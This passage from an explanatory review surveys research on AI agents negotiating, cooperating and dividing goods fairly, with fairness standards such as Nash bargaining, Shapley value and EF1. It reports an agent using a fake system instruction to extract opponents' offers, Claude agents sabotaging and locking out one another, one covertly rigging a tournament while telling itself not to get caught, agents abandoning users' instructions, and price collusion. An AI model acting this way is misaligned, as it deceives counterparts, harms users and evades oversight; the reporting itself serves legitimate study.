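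In the most severe setting, the lake's capacity shrank to 56 units. A lake of that size can supply 28 units per round, enough for exactly four agents. No group of talking agents kept all its members from starving. Rehm also let agents write binding laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. Laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75.0% when fish were plentiful, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the severe setting, the rate rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

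The agents did propose the obvious remedy, expulsion. Across all three settings, 16.9% of their proposals would have expelled a member named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of those passed. Self-interest explains some of the votes. Qwen 3.5 122B approved expulsion laws it had written 85% of the time when they removed another agent and 3% of the time when they removed Qwen itself. But the member facing expulsion has only one of the five votes, and the other four members would gain. Reluctance to name a victim seems to have mattered too. Rehm tested different versions of one such law, and voters approved it on 8% of ballots when it removed a named agent immediately and on 55% when the removal would come later and the ballot listed no effects.

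Success rose to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs) when the group had a shared reserve of 100 units, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Extended reasoning also produced 11 successes, but every one of those groups had reduced its membership. A group that fishes sustainably falls at most 7 units short per round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the reserve could feed everybody. Agents could therefore look for a deal that left everyone better off, whereas without the reserve somebody had to lose.

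### Promises in a game with one winner

In O'Neill and colleagues' four-player board game, only one player can win, so keeping a promise may help a rival. Even so, the models kept 70.2% of their commitments and humans kept 65.4%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Humans were significantly less reliable only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, although the paper's abstract describes humans as "significantly less reliable partners".

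These rates are surprisingly high for promises that nobody enforces. One reason may be that players meet repeatedly during a game, so a player that breaks a deal risks losing an ally or provoking an attack. Some promises also require no change of plans. A player that agrees not to attack a neighbour may never have intended to, but keeping that promise counts as much as keeping a promise to send troops.

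The models were easier to bargain with than humans. They closed 67.6% of their deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for humans, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 79.8%. The models also promised to send troops more often than they received such promises (0.38 versus 0.28 times per deal), while humans made far fewer of these promises than they received (0.06 versus 0.35).

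O'Neill and colleagues then changed one agent at a time and kept its three opponents unchanged. Each version played from the same 162 starting positions.

| Change to the agent | Games won | Deals without a counteroffer | Negotiations with deception | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 68.5% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% | – | – | – |
| Told to stay with one partner | 16.7% | 66.9% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
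| Told to make ambitious demands | 30.9% | 51.5% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Told to ask for troops | 30.9% | 55.2% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 60.6% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

Losing the ability to negotiate nearly halved an agent's chance of winning. Its opponents could still negotiate with each other, so the result shows how much an individual player needs allies, not that negotiation benefits the players as a group. Every game has one winner whether or not the players negotiate, and a deal between two of the four players often comes at the expense of the other two.

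The agent that stayed with one partner became more honest and kept more of its commitments, as the theory of repeated interaction predicts. It won less often than the unmodified agent, although the difference was not statistically significant. The deceptive agent won the most games, but its opponents had no instructions to watch for lies, and deception would probably work less well against players that expected it.

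Some models are easier to deceive than others. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a Claude model had to choose between routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The model was not warned that a scout might be unreliable, but it could have caught the liar by comparing the reports, which overlapped. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, stayed near 85%.

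### Warm and ruthless negotiators

In a much larger experiment, agents could not break the deals they made, so the only problem was reaching one. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition at MIT in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. Agents could walk away without a deal, but any deal they made fixed their scores. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations among agents from 253 participants. The *PNAS* version covers more than 180,000, according to an MIT press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026).

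In the chair sale, the two sides bargain over price alone, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. The lease and the job offer involve several issues, so the two sides can make trades like the one between the landlord and the tenant. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the value an agent created (the total for both sides) separately from the value it claimed for itself. They had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on the agent's own interests.

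Warm agents reached deals more often in all three situations. In the lease and job negotiations, they also created more value and earned more points overall, because fewer of their negotiations failed. When they did reach a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents and created no more value. Dominant agents were no more likely to reach a deal. They earned more points from the deals they made, but the combined total for both sides was smaller.

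An agent can get worse terms and still earn more on average if it closes more deals. In a hypothetical example, a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and earns 45 points per deal, which averages 36 points per negotiation. A ruthless agent earns 60 points per deal but closes only half of its negotiations, so it averages 30.

One participant's agent, "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it did poorly even at claiming value for itself. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it had learned to get as much as it could. It did well on both deals and points, which suggests that warmth and dominance can work together. Before each negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote down its priorities, its estimate of the other side's priorities, and the point at which it would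 walk away. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for both creating and claiming value.

Talk also exposed agents to a trick that would hardly work on a person. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers from first to last, with a promise to keep them private. It then used the answers to bargain. No other agent claimed more value, but its opponents rated their negotiations with it among the worst in the competition.

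All the agents ran on the same small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their prompts. Participants chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written better prompts in other ways. The study therefore shows that warmth was associated with more deals, but not that warmth caused them.

The results seem to contradict those of O'Neill and colleagues, whose agents won more games when they made bigger demands. The results may differ because of how readily opponents walked away. In the board game, the demanding agent still reached a deal in 95.1% of its negotiations, slightly more than before, so its demands did it little harm. In the MIT competition, every agent's standard instructions included a reminder that it could leave without a deal, and many agents did leave when the other side was ruthless.

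### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also studied a conflict in which the agents did not at first know they had anything to negotiate, because none knew the others existed. Three copies of a Claude model shared one machine, and each had four hours to translate the same piece of software into a different programming language. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model.

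With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's work, disguised their own programs and locked each other out of the machine. Some runs ended when one agent won by force or all but one gave up. A run ended in a truce if all three agreed to stop or settled the dispute another way. Some conflicts were still going on when time ran out.

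Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, leaving dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

A truce usually began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't attacking it out of malice. The agents had no dedicated channel for talking, so they left messages in shared files and in the notes attached to their changes. They apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to decide. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept fighting because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals.

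More capable models did not always start more peacefully. Mythos models often locked the others out first, and in some runs they later undid this and agreed to a truce. The 98% figure is therefore based on how the conflicts ended, and it includes some runs in which an attack succeeded. Each run also used copies of the same model, so truces may have been easier to reach than between different models.

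A truce also leaves at least two of the three users without the translation they asked for, because at most one can go ahead. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The tournament wasn't entirely impartial, because the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and warned itself in its private reasoning not to get caught. The losing agents may have conceded too much by the standard of loyalty that Wyse and colleagues describe. But fighting on would probably have left all three users with a broken system, and most of them would presumably want the agents to stop and ask a human.

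### Why talk sometimes fails

Talking helped most in these experiments when every party could gain from a deal and nobody had a strong reason to break it afterwards. The MIT competition met the second condition by making deals final. In the fishery with plenty of fish, agents saw each other's catches every month and could respond to cheating. Once fish ran short, there were not enough for everyone whatever the agents agreed, and even binding laws helped very little.

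But repeated play does not guarantee that agents keep their promises. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Anthropic does not report how many rounds they played or whether they knew when the game would end. If they did know, they could have expected each other to defect in the last round, which would have removed the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

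The same company's pricing experiment turned out very differently. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each was told to maximise its own profits. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any channel also colluded, by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny. In this case, agents could collude just by seeing their rivals' prices, and talking mostly made the arrangement explicit.

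Agents may also fail to share important facts, even when their interests agree. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among individual agents. A single agent with all the information nearly always chose correctly. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. No agent had anything to gain by hiding a fact or breaking a promise, so better enforcement would not have helped.

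## What is a fair split, and which standard do language models follow?

Agents that agree to cooperate still have to divide the gain, such as the 9 points in the Escape Room. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have proposed several standards for a fair split. These mostly give the same split when the players are in equal positions, but often differ otherwise.

### Two agents with something to share

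The simplest standard, equitability, gives every agent the same payoff. In the Escape Room, the door-taker (the agent that leaves through the door) pays the lever-puller 5.5, so each agent gets 4.5.

John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), started from the players' outside options. If these are d₁ and d₂, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement, with payoffs u₁ and u₂, that maximises

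(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

provided that neither player falls below its outside option. In the Escape Room with outside options of 0, a payment of 2 gives a product of 1 × 8 = 8, a payment of 4 gives 3 × 6 = 18, and a payment of 5.5 gives 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, which is the maximum.

Nash derived this formula from four conditions. The agreement must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible. Players in identical positions must get the same payoff. Ruling out agreements that the players would not have chosen anyway must not change the result, and neither must changing the units of a player's payoff. This last condition is useful for language-model agents because their points depend on the experimenter's scoring rule. If one agent's prompt awards ten times as many points for the same success, equal payoffs are no longer a meaningful standard, but Nash's formula still leads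 to the same agreement.

When players can transfer points one for one, the Nash solution gives each player its outside option plus half the surplus. If the door-taker could force the door by itself and end up with 3 points, the surplus would fall from 9 to 6. The door-taker would then get 3 + 3 = 6 and the lever-puller 0 + 3 = 3, and the payment would fall to 4. Equalizing payoffs would still give each player 4.5.

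The lever-puller could reasonably complain about the Nash split. It gives up as much to pull the lever as before, yet it gets 1.5 points less because the other agent happens to have an alternative. The door-taker could reply that with equal payoffs it would gain only 1.5 points from the deal, while the lever-puller would gain 4.5. If forcing the door were worth 5 points, an equal split would give the door-taker no reason to cooperate, as with the stronger agent in the trading game.

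### The Shapley value

With three or more players, some may be able to cooperate without the others. Lloyd Shapley, in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), proposed paying each player according to what it adds to such groups. Let v(C) be the total payoff that a group C can get by itself. When player i joins C, its marginal contribution is v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C), the group's payoff with the player minus its payoff without. The Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all the orders in which the players could arrive one by one. For n players, it is

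φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every group C that does not include player i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of C come before player i.

Two players can arrive in only two orders. In the version of the Escape Room where the door-taker can get 3 points alone, the door-taker adds 3 if it arrives first, and the lever-puller then adds 6. If the lever-puller arrives first, it adds 0 and the door-taker then adds 9. The averages are 6 for the door-taker and 3 for the lever-puller, the same as the Nash solution. The two standards always agree for two players who can transfer points. If both outside options are 0, both averages are 4.5, which is how Hua and colleagues got a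 payment of 5.5.

The result depends on averaging over all the orders. Hua and colleagues also print a formula for scoring a finished game. It uses a player's contribution to the full group in place of its contribution to each smaller group. Taken literally, it would give each agent in the Escape Room 9 points, or 18 in total, but there are only 9 to share.

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

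- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole group's payoff.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same to every group get the same share.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the same players play two separate games, a player's share of the combined payoff is the sum of its shares in each.

The first three sound like fairness, and *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024) uses a similar list to define fair credit for programs that learn from rewards. Additivity is harder to defend morally. Someone who did badly in one game might reasonably expect a larger share of the next, and additivity rules that out. Without it, though, many other rules would also satisfy the remaining conditions.

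### When groups can walk away

Donald Gillies developed another standard, the core, in the 1950s and set it out in *Solutions to General Non-Zero-Sum Games* (1959). A division is in the core if it shares out the whole payoff and no group of players could get more by leaving and cooperating among themselves. In the Escape Room, if the door-taker can get 3 alone, every split that gives the door-taker at least 3 and the lever-puller at least 0 is in the core. Any payment from 1 to 7 meets these conditions, so the core rules out some deals but still leaves a range of possible ones.

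The core can be far more restrictive with three players. In the glove game, A has a left glove, and B and C each have a right glove. A pair is worth 1 point and a single glove is worth nothing. The table shows how many points each player adds in every possible order of arrival.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
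| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

The only division in the core gives A everything. A and B can make a pair without C, so together they must get at least 1 point, which leaves nothing for C. A and C can do the same without B, so B gets nothing either. Under the Shapley value, A and B get only 5/6 between them, so they could drop C and share the extra 1/6.

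Competition gives the same result as the core. If B asks A for 1/6 of a point in return for its glove, C can offer its own for 1/10, and the two can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches zero. But B and C could agree to sell only together. A would then face a single seller, and an even split of the surplus would give A 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. The core assumes that a group will break up whenever some of its members can do better elsewhere, but B and C have reason to stay together.

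Here is how the standards compare on all three problems. For the Escape Room, the door-taker's payoff comes first.

| Standard | Escape Room, both outside options 0 | Escape Room, door-taker can get 3 alone | Glove game (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.5 and 4.5 | 6 and 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 4.5 and 4.5 | 6 and 3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
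| Core | any split with at least 0 each | any split with at least 3 and 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The Nash solution gives equal shares in the glove game because it is based only on what happens if all three players fail to agree, in which case each gets 0. It doesn't account for the deals that two of them could make without the third.

The Shapley value is always in the core of a convex game, which is a game where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the group it joins gets larger. Wang builds on convex games for this reason. The glove game isn't convex, because C adds 1 point to A alone but nothing to A and B together. In some games the core is empty. If any two of three players can claim 1 point by majority vote, a division in the core must give each pair at least 1. That would take 1.5 points in total, but there is only 1 to share, so some pair can always do better by leaving.

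### Goods that nobody can cut in half

A house or a computer is harder to divide than points or money. People also value such goods differently, so there may be no common unit for comparing their shares. A split is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Duncan Foley's *Resource Allocation and the Public Sector* (1967) is one of the usual sources for this standard. Each person judges all the shares by their own values, so nobody has to decide whether one person's 40 points of satisfaction equal another's.

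*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example of how much the standards can differ, even with only two people and three goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. A person's payoff is the sum of the values of the goods they get.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Payoffs | What the division achieves |
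|---|---|---|---|
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal payoffs |
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 and 40 | No envy |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Best result for the worse-off person |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | Highest total |

The equal division leaves good 2 unused, and both people would be better off with the envy-free division, though that leaves good 3 unused. Each person values the three goods at 100 in total, so if they share out all three, each needs at least 50 by their own values to avoid envy, and no division achieves this. The maximin standard, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gives the worse-off person as much as possible. In this example it leaves the first person envious, because they value their own share at 45 and the other person's share, goods 2 and 3, at 55.

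Dividing everything can make envy unavoidable, so Eric Budish proposed a weaker standard in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2011). Under envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1, a person may envy someone else's share, but the envy must disappear if one good is removed from that share. For example, if the first person gets goods 1 and 3, the second person values that share at 60 and their own at 40. Without good 1, the first person's share is worth only 25 to the second person, so the division is EF1.

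An EF1 division always exists when values add up, and people can find one by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining good. The result can depend on who picks first. In the example, the first person gets 80 and the second gets 40 if the first person picks first, but the first gets 45 and the second gets 65 if the second person picks first.

Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, found a better rule. It chooses the division that maximises the product of the payoffs, as Nash's rule does when the outside options are 0. This division is always EF1 and Pareto efficient. In the example, the largest product is 80 × 40 = 3,200, so this rule also gives the first person goods 1 and 3. The second person gets good 2, which they value most, though an 80–40 split may look unfair.

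### What models choose when they divide for others

Hosseini and Khanna took ten such problems from a 2007 questionnaire study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, for the fairest division 100 times per problem, and compared the models' answers with people's. The table shows the two most common kinds of answer across all ten problems. "Only" means the division met no other standard.

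| | Most common | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| People | Equal payoffs only (12.4%) | Envy-free only (9.9%) |
| GPT-4o | Pareto efficient only (20.4%) | Highest total (11.2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pareto efficient only (14.9%) | Envy-free and Pareto efficient (14.8%) |
| Llama 3 70B | Highest total (30.8%) | Pareto efficient only (26.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Envy-free only (19.0%) | Pareto efficient only (16.8%) |

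People disagreed among themselves too, as the low percentages show, but they were much more willing than the models to give up some value for equality. In one problem, only one division gave everyone the same payoff. People chose it in 32.6% of their answers, GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never chose it. But like people, the models threw away a good that nobody valued much when giving it to someone would have caused envy. Claude's answers were envy-free 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people's.

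The models rarely used money to reduce inequality. In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money, each unit worth 1 point.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets good 1, the second good 2 and the third good 3, their payoffs are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings all three to 45, but the third person still envies the first, because good 1 is worth 50 to them. Giving the money to the third person instead removes that envy but leaves the payoffs at 45, 40 and 50. People proposed the equal division in 55.1% of their answers and the envy-free one in 12.7%. GPT-4o proposed the equal division 8% of the time and Gemini 2%, while Claude and Llama proposed neither division.

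When everyone had identical values, all the models except GPT-4o split the money evenly, which isn't fair. For example, suppose two people both value one good at 60 and another at 40, and there are 20 units of money to divide. If each person gets one good, an even split of the money gives payoffs of 70 and 50, but giving all of it to the person with the worse good gives both 60.

### Failing to find a fair division or not wanting one

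Hosseini and Khanna also had the models choose from a short menu of divisions instead of working one out, and two of them changed their answers greatly. GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Llama picked it in less than 1% of its answers, and Gemini in less than 2%. Gemini most often chose the division with the highest total, even though that division left large gaps between people.

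GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to have favoured equality but failed to find equal divisions. Their explanations support this, because the models gave out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. That procedure tends to produce a high total payoff and sometimes avoids envy, but it rarely produces equal payoffs. The explanations also contained errors, such as misjudging which of two numbers was larger. Even when the prompt said that the model cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o found an equal division only about 17% of the time, and the other models almost never did.

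Poor search cannot fully explain the results for Llama and Gemini, since the menu included the equal division. They may have understood "fairest" to mean most valuable overall, or found the menu hard to evaluate. A menu also makes it easier to please the questioner. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models how many people had chosen each option, every model changed its most frequent choice.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah ran a larger test in *Don't Try This at Home*, again with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared the models with standard algorithms rather than with people. Some problems had random values, with two to eight people and five goods per person. Another 4,835 came from Spliddit, a website that people had used to divide real goods. Most of these had two or three people and six goods or fewer.

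The researchers measured fairness by how close each division came to EF1. Suppose someone values their own share at 12, another person's share at 24, and the most valuable good in that other share at 8. Without that good, the other share is worth 16, so this pair scores 12/16 = 0.75. A division's score is the lowest score among its pairs, capped at 1.

Claude did best. It reached about 99% of the highest possible total value on the random problems and about 95% on the Spliddit problems. Its divisions were also fairer by the EF1 measure than those made by giving each good to whoever valued it most. GPT-4o was about as fair as that simple rule on the random problems but wasted more value in large ones, and Gemini was less fair than GPT-4o. Maximising Nash welfare gave a better overall balance of fairness and value than any of the models. The models also got worse as the problems grew, which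 is unsurprising because the number of possible divisions rises from 1,024 for two people and ten goods to more than 10³⁶ for eight people and 40 goods.

Changing the story from company teams dividing machines to siblings dividing a dead parent's heirlooms made little difference to how the models split the goods. Listing everyone's values good by good, instead of person by person, slightly raised the total value, probably because it showed more clearly who valued each good most. Asking Claude or Gemini for EF1 or maximum Nash welfare by name worked no better than asking them to be fair. GPT-4o followed such requests more closely. When told to seek EF1, it produced fairer divisions with noticeably lower total value.

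Cookson and colleagues told the models to give only the final division, without any reasoning, and left out OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because of its cost. Their results therefore show how these models divide things without reasoning first. A newer agent that can reason at length or run a program could use the Nash welfare algorithm if someone told it which standard to apply. Neither study establishes which standard a current model would choose on its own.

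### When the dividers are also the claimants

Hosseini and Khanna tested self-interest in a limited way by giving a model a share in the division it was making. The models' answers changed, although the structure of the problem stayed the same. In further tests, some models favoured themselves and others sacrificed their own share to benefit someone else. People's answers did not differ significantly between the same two problems, though a share in a questionnaire is a weak incentive to favour oneself.

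In a negotiation, nobody can impose a division, so the result depends on both sides. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) studied agents that negotiate over items each side values differently. They compared nine language-model variants with programs trained by trial and error and with simple fixed strategies.

The researchers compare agents using what they call a meta-game, rather than ranking them by average score. Its players can be thought of as two users who each choose an agent to negotiate for them. The researchers estimate the payoff for each pairing of agents from actual negotiations, then look for a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, which may be a mixture of agents. They repeat the calculation on resampled data to test how far the results could be due to chance.

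An invented example with a tough agent and a flexible one shows why this is more informative than an average. The table gives the row agent's payoff.

| | Against tough | Against flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Tough** | 2 | 7 |
| **Flexible** | 3 | 5 |

If everyone sends the flexible agent, each user gets 5, but any one of them could get 7 by switching to the tough agent. If everyone sends the tough agent, switching to the flexible one raises a user's payoff from 2 to 3. In equilibrium, two-thirds of agents are tough, and both kinds earn 11/3, or about 3.67. A pushover that gets 1 against the tough agent and 5 against the flexible one would earn only 7/3 in this mix, about 1.33 less than the others. This shortfall is its regret, and an agent with positive regret does not survive in equilibrium. The agents that do survive need not be good for the group, since every user would earn more, 5 each,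 if all of them sent flexible agents.

Smithline and colleagues measured the agents' competitiveness by regret and their fairness by total payoff and envy. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best balance of joint value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models had systematic weaknesses against Tough, a fixed, uncompromising strategy. More detailed advice in the prompt reduced the agents' blatant mistakes.

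These results are hard to reduce to a single ranking of models by fairness. Claude divided goods best in the Toronto test but was among the models that a rigid opponent could exploit. GPT-4o rarely produced equal payoffs for other people, yet it did well on fairness when bargaining for itself. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but a model's answers as a judge are clearly a poor guide to what it will get as a negotiator. The equilibrium also depends on which agents are in the test, so adding a better negotiator could remove an agent that now seems likely to stay in it.

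### Why a fair judge may be an unfair bargainer

A judge is told to divide fairly, while a negotiator is usually told to do well for one side. The negotiator can also choose the fairness standard that favors it. In the Escape Room with unequal outside options, the door-taker can cite Nash and ask for 6 of the 9 points, while the lever-puller can cite equality and ask for 4.5. These demands total 10.5 points, so they can't both be met. Both standards are defensible, so two agents that sincerely care about fairness could still fail to agree.

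Judges also have better information than negotiators. In both studies of third-party division, the prompt listed everybody's values. Negotiators usually know only their own, and a fair rule can reward them for lying. Suppose the agents agree to use the Nash solution, but only the door-taker knows what it could earn alone. If the true figure is 0, it gets 4.5 points by reporting honestly and 6 by claiming the figure is 3. If both agents claim they could earn 5 alone, they appear to need 10 points between them, so they walk away from a deal worth 9.

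Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade, make honesty each side's best strategy and let both sides refuse a bad deal without a subsidy. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) uses this result to explain why traders with private values must balance their own gain against trades that help both sides. Its test game puts language models, specialised statistical programs and 216 people in that position.

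A fair-minded negotiator also has to deal with opponents that are not fair-minded. If it always proposes an even split and always gives way to avoid a breakdown, a tough opponent can take most of the surplus, and the result is unfair even though only one side wanted that. To get a fair result, a negotiator, unlike a judge, must be willing to refuse an unfair offer and risk leaving both sides without a deal.

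Some evidence suggests that models bargain more fairly than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which covers 15 comparisons of models with people, reports that models were generally "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" in games of bargaining, cooperation and coordination. But these three descriptions can conflict. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the Nash equilibrium rules out cooperating. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or reject it, the standard equilibrium gives the proposer nearly everything. The evidence is also thin, because the paper draws on abstracts that seldom give the size of the difference between models and people.

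In a much larger set of negotiations between models, fairness seemed to depend on how well matched they were. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, negotiated treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable agents created more value for the two sides together, but they also took more of it from weaker opponents. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models, and differences in capability did less damage in the treaty game than in the other two.

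## Does the agent that moves first get a larger share?

Two equally capable agents with the same outside options can still end up with unequal shares if one of them goes first. People use the name "first-mover advantage" for at least three different effects. An agent has proposal power if the rules let it make an offer that the other side can only accept or refuse. Anchoring means that the first number named in a negotiation pulls the final price towards it, even though the other side is free to name a different one. And if a buyer takes the first adequate offer instead of comparing several, whoever replies fastest wins the deal. (Hua and colleagues also report an advantage for agents that reach an agreement early.)

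Perfectly rational players would still have proposal power. Anchoring and hasty acceptance depend much more on the model, so a better one might avoid them under the same rules.

### One offer, take it or leave it

In the Escape Room, any payment to the lever-puller between 1 and 10 points leaves both agents better off. Suppose one agent names a payment, the other can only accept or refuse, and the program enforces the deal. If the door-taker makes the offer, it can propose 1.01. The lever-puller would end with 0.01 instead of 0, so a selfish one accepts, and the door-taker keeps 8.99. If the lever-puller makes the offer, it can ask for 9.99, which leaves it with 8.99 and the door-taker with 0.01. Whichever agent makes the only offer can therefore get nearly all of the 9-point surplus.

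Economists study this situation with the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder refuses the proposer's split. Contrary to game theory's prediction, human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average and most often exactly half, partly because responders tend to reject very unequal offers.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models, as proposers, to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model played for itself in some prompts and advised a person in others, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. In separate prompts, the researchers asked for the lowest share the model would accept as responder. The table gives averages, with the changes in percentage points.

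| Model | Share offered | Change when the stake is ten times larger | Change when the responder is human | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | no clear change | +6.8 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −23.6 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −5.1 | +27.2 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 | no clear change | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +6.6 | 46.7% |
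| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 | +12.9 | 36.3% |

These averages cover games with people as well as games between AIs. If two copies of GPT-5 mini played each other and the responder accepted, the proposer would keep about 93% of the money on average. In the same game between two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, the proposer would keep less than 10%, so moving first would be a disadvantage. Across all the games, two models offered more than half on average, which neither selfishness nor ordinary fairness explains. In their written reasons, they mostly described refusal as the main danger and a generous offer as the safest way to avoid it. Mistral once advised a person to keep $1 and offer the other $9 to an AI.

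Some models bargained harder for a user than for themselves. With $10 at stake and an AI as the opponent, Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of the money when it played for itself and 20% when it advised a person. The prompts did not tell the model to maximise anything, so giving the money away did not break an instruction. The answer format may also have confused the smaller models, because it asked for an amount to "keep" and an amount to "distribute", while the prompt described the whole sum as money to distribute.

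To estimate how much the proposers gave up, the researchers assumed that a person would accept 25% or more and that an AI would accept the average minimum the same model had named. Playing for itself against an AI, GPT-5 mini lost 8% of the highest possible payoff, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 96%. Against people, GPT-5 mini lost 60%, because many of its offers were below 25% and so counted as refused. Greedy and generous offers can therefore produce equally large losses. DeepSeek lost 100% when it advised a person playing an AI, because it recommended offering about 10%, less than it would have accepted as the responder.

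A proposer also needs to know how little the other side will accept. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), ten models bargained over a price, sometimes with a limit of two messages, enough for little more than an offer and an answer. When sellers moved first under this limit, giving them exact information about the buyer's value raised their average gain for all ten models, compared with giving both sides rough information. When buyers moved first, giving exact information only to the seller brought sellers no gain in nine of the ten, because an agent that can only accept or reject an offer has little use for knowing the other side's limit.

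### When the other side can make a counteroffer

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Ariel Rubinstein analyzed bargaining in which two players take turns making offers until they agree. Payoffs lose value with each round of delay. A player's discount factor is the fraction of a payoff's value that survives one round, so a player with a discount factor of 0.9 loses a tenth of the remaining value each round.

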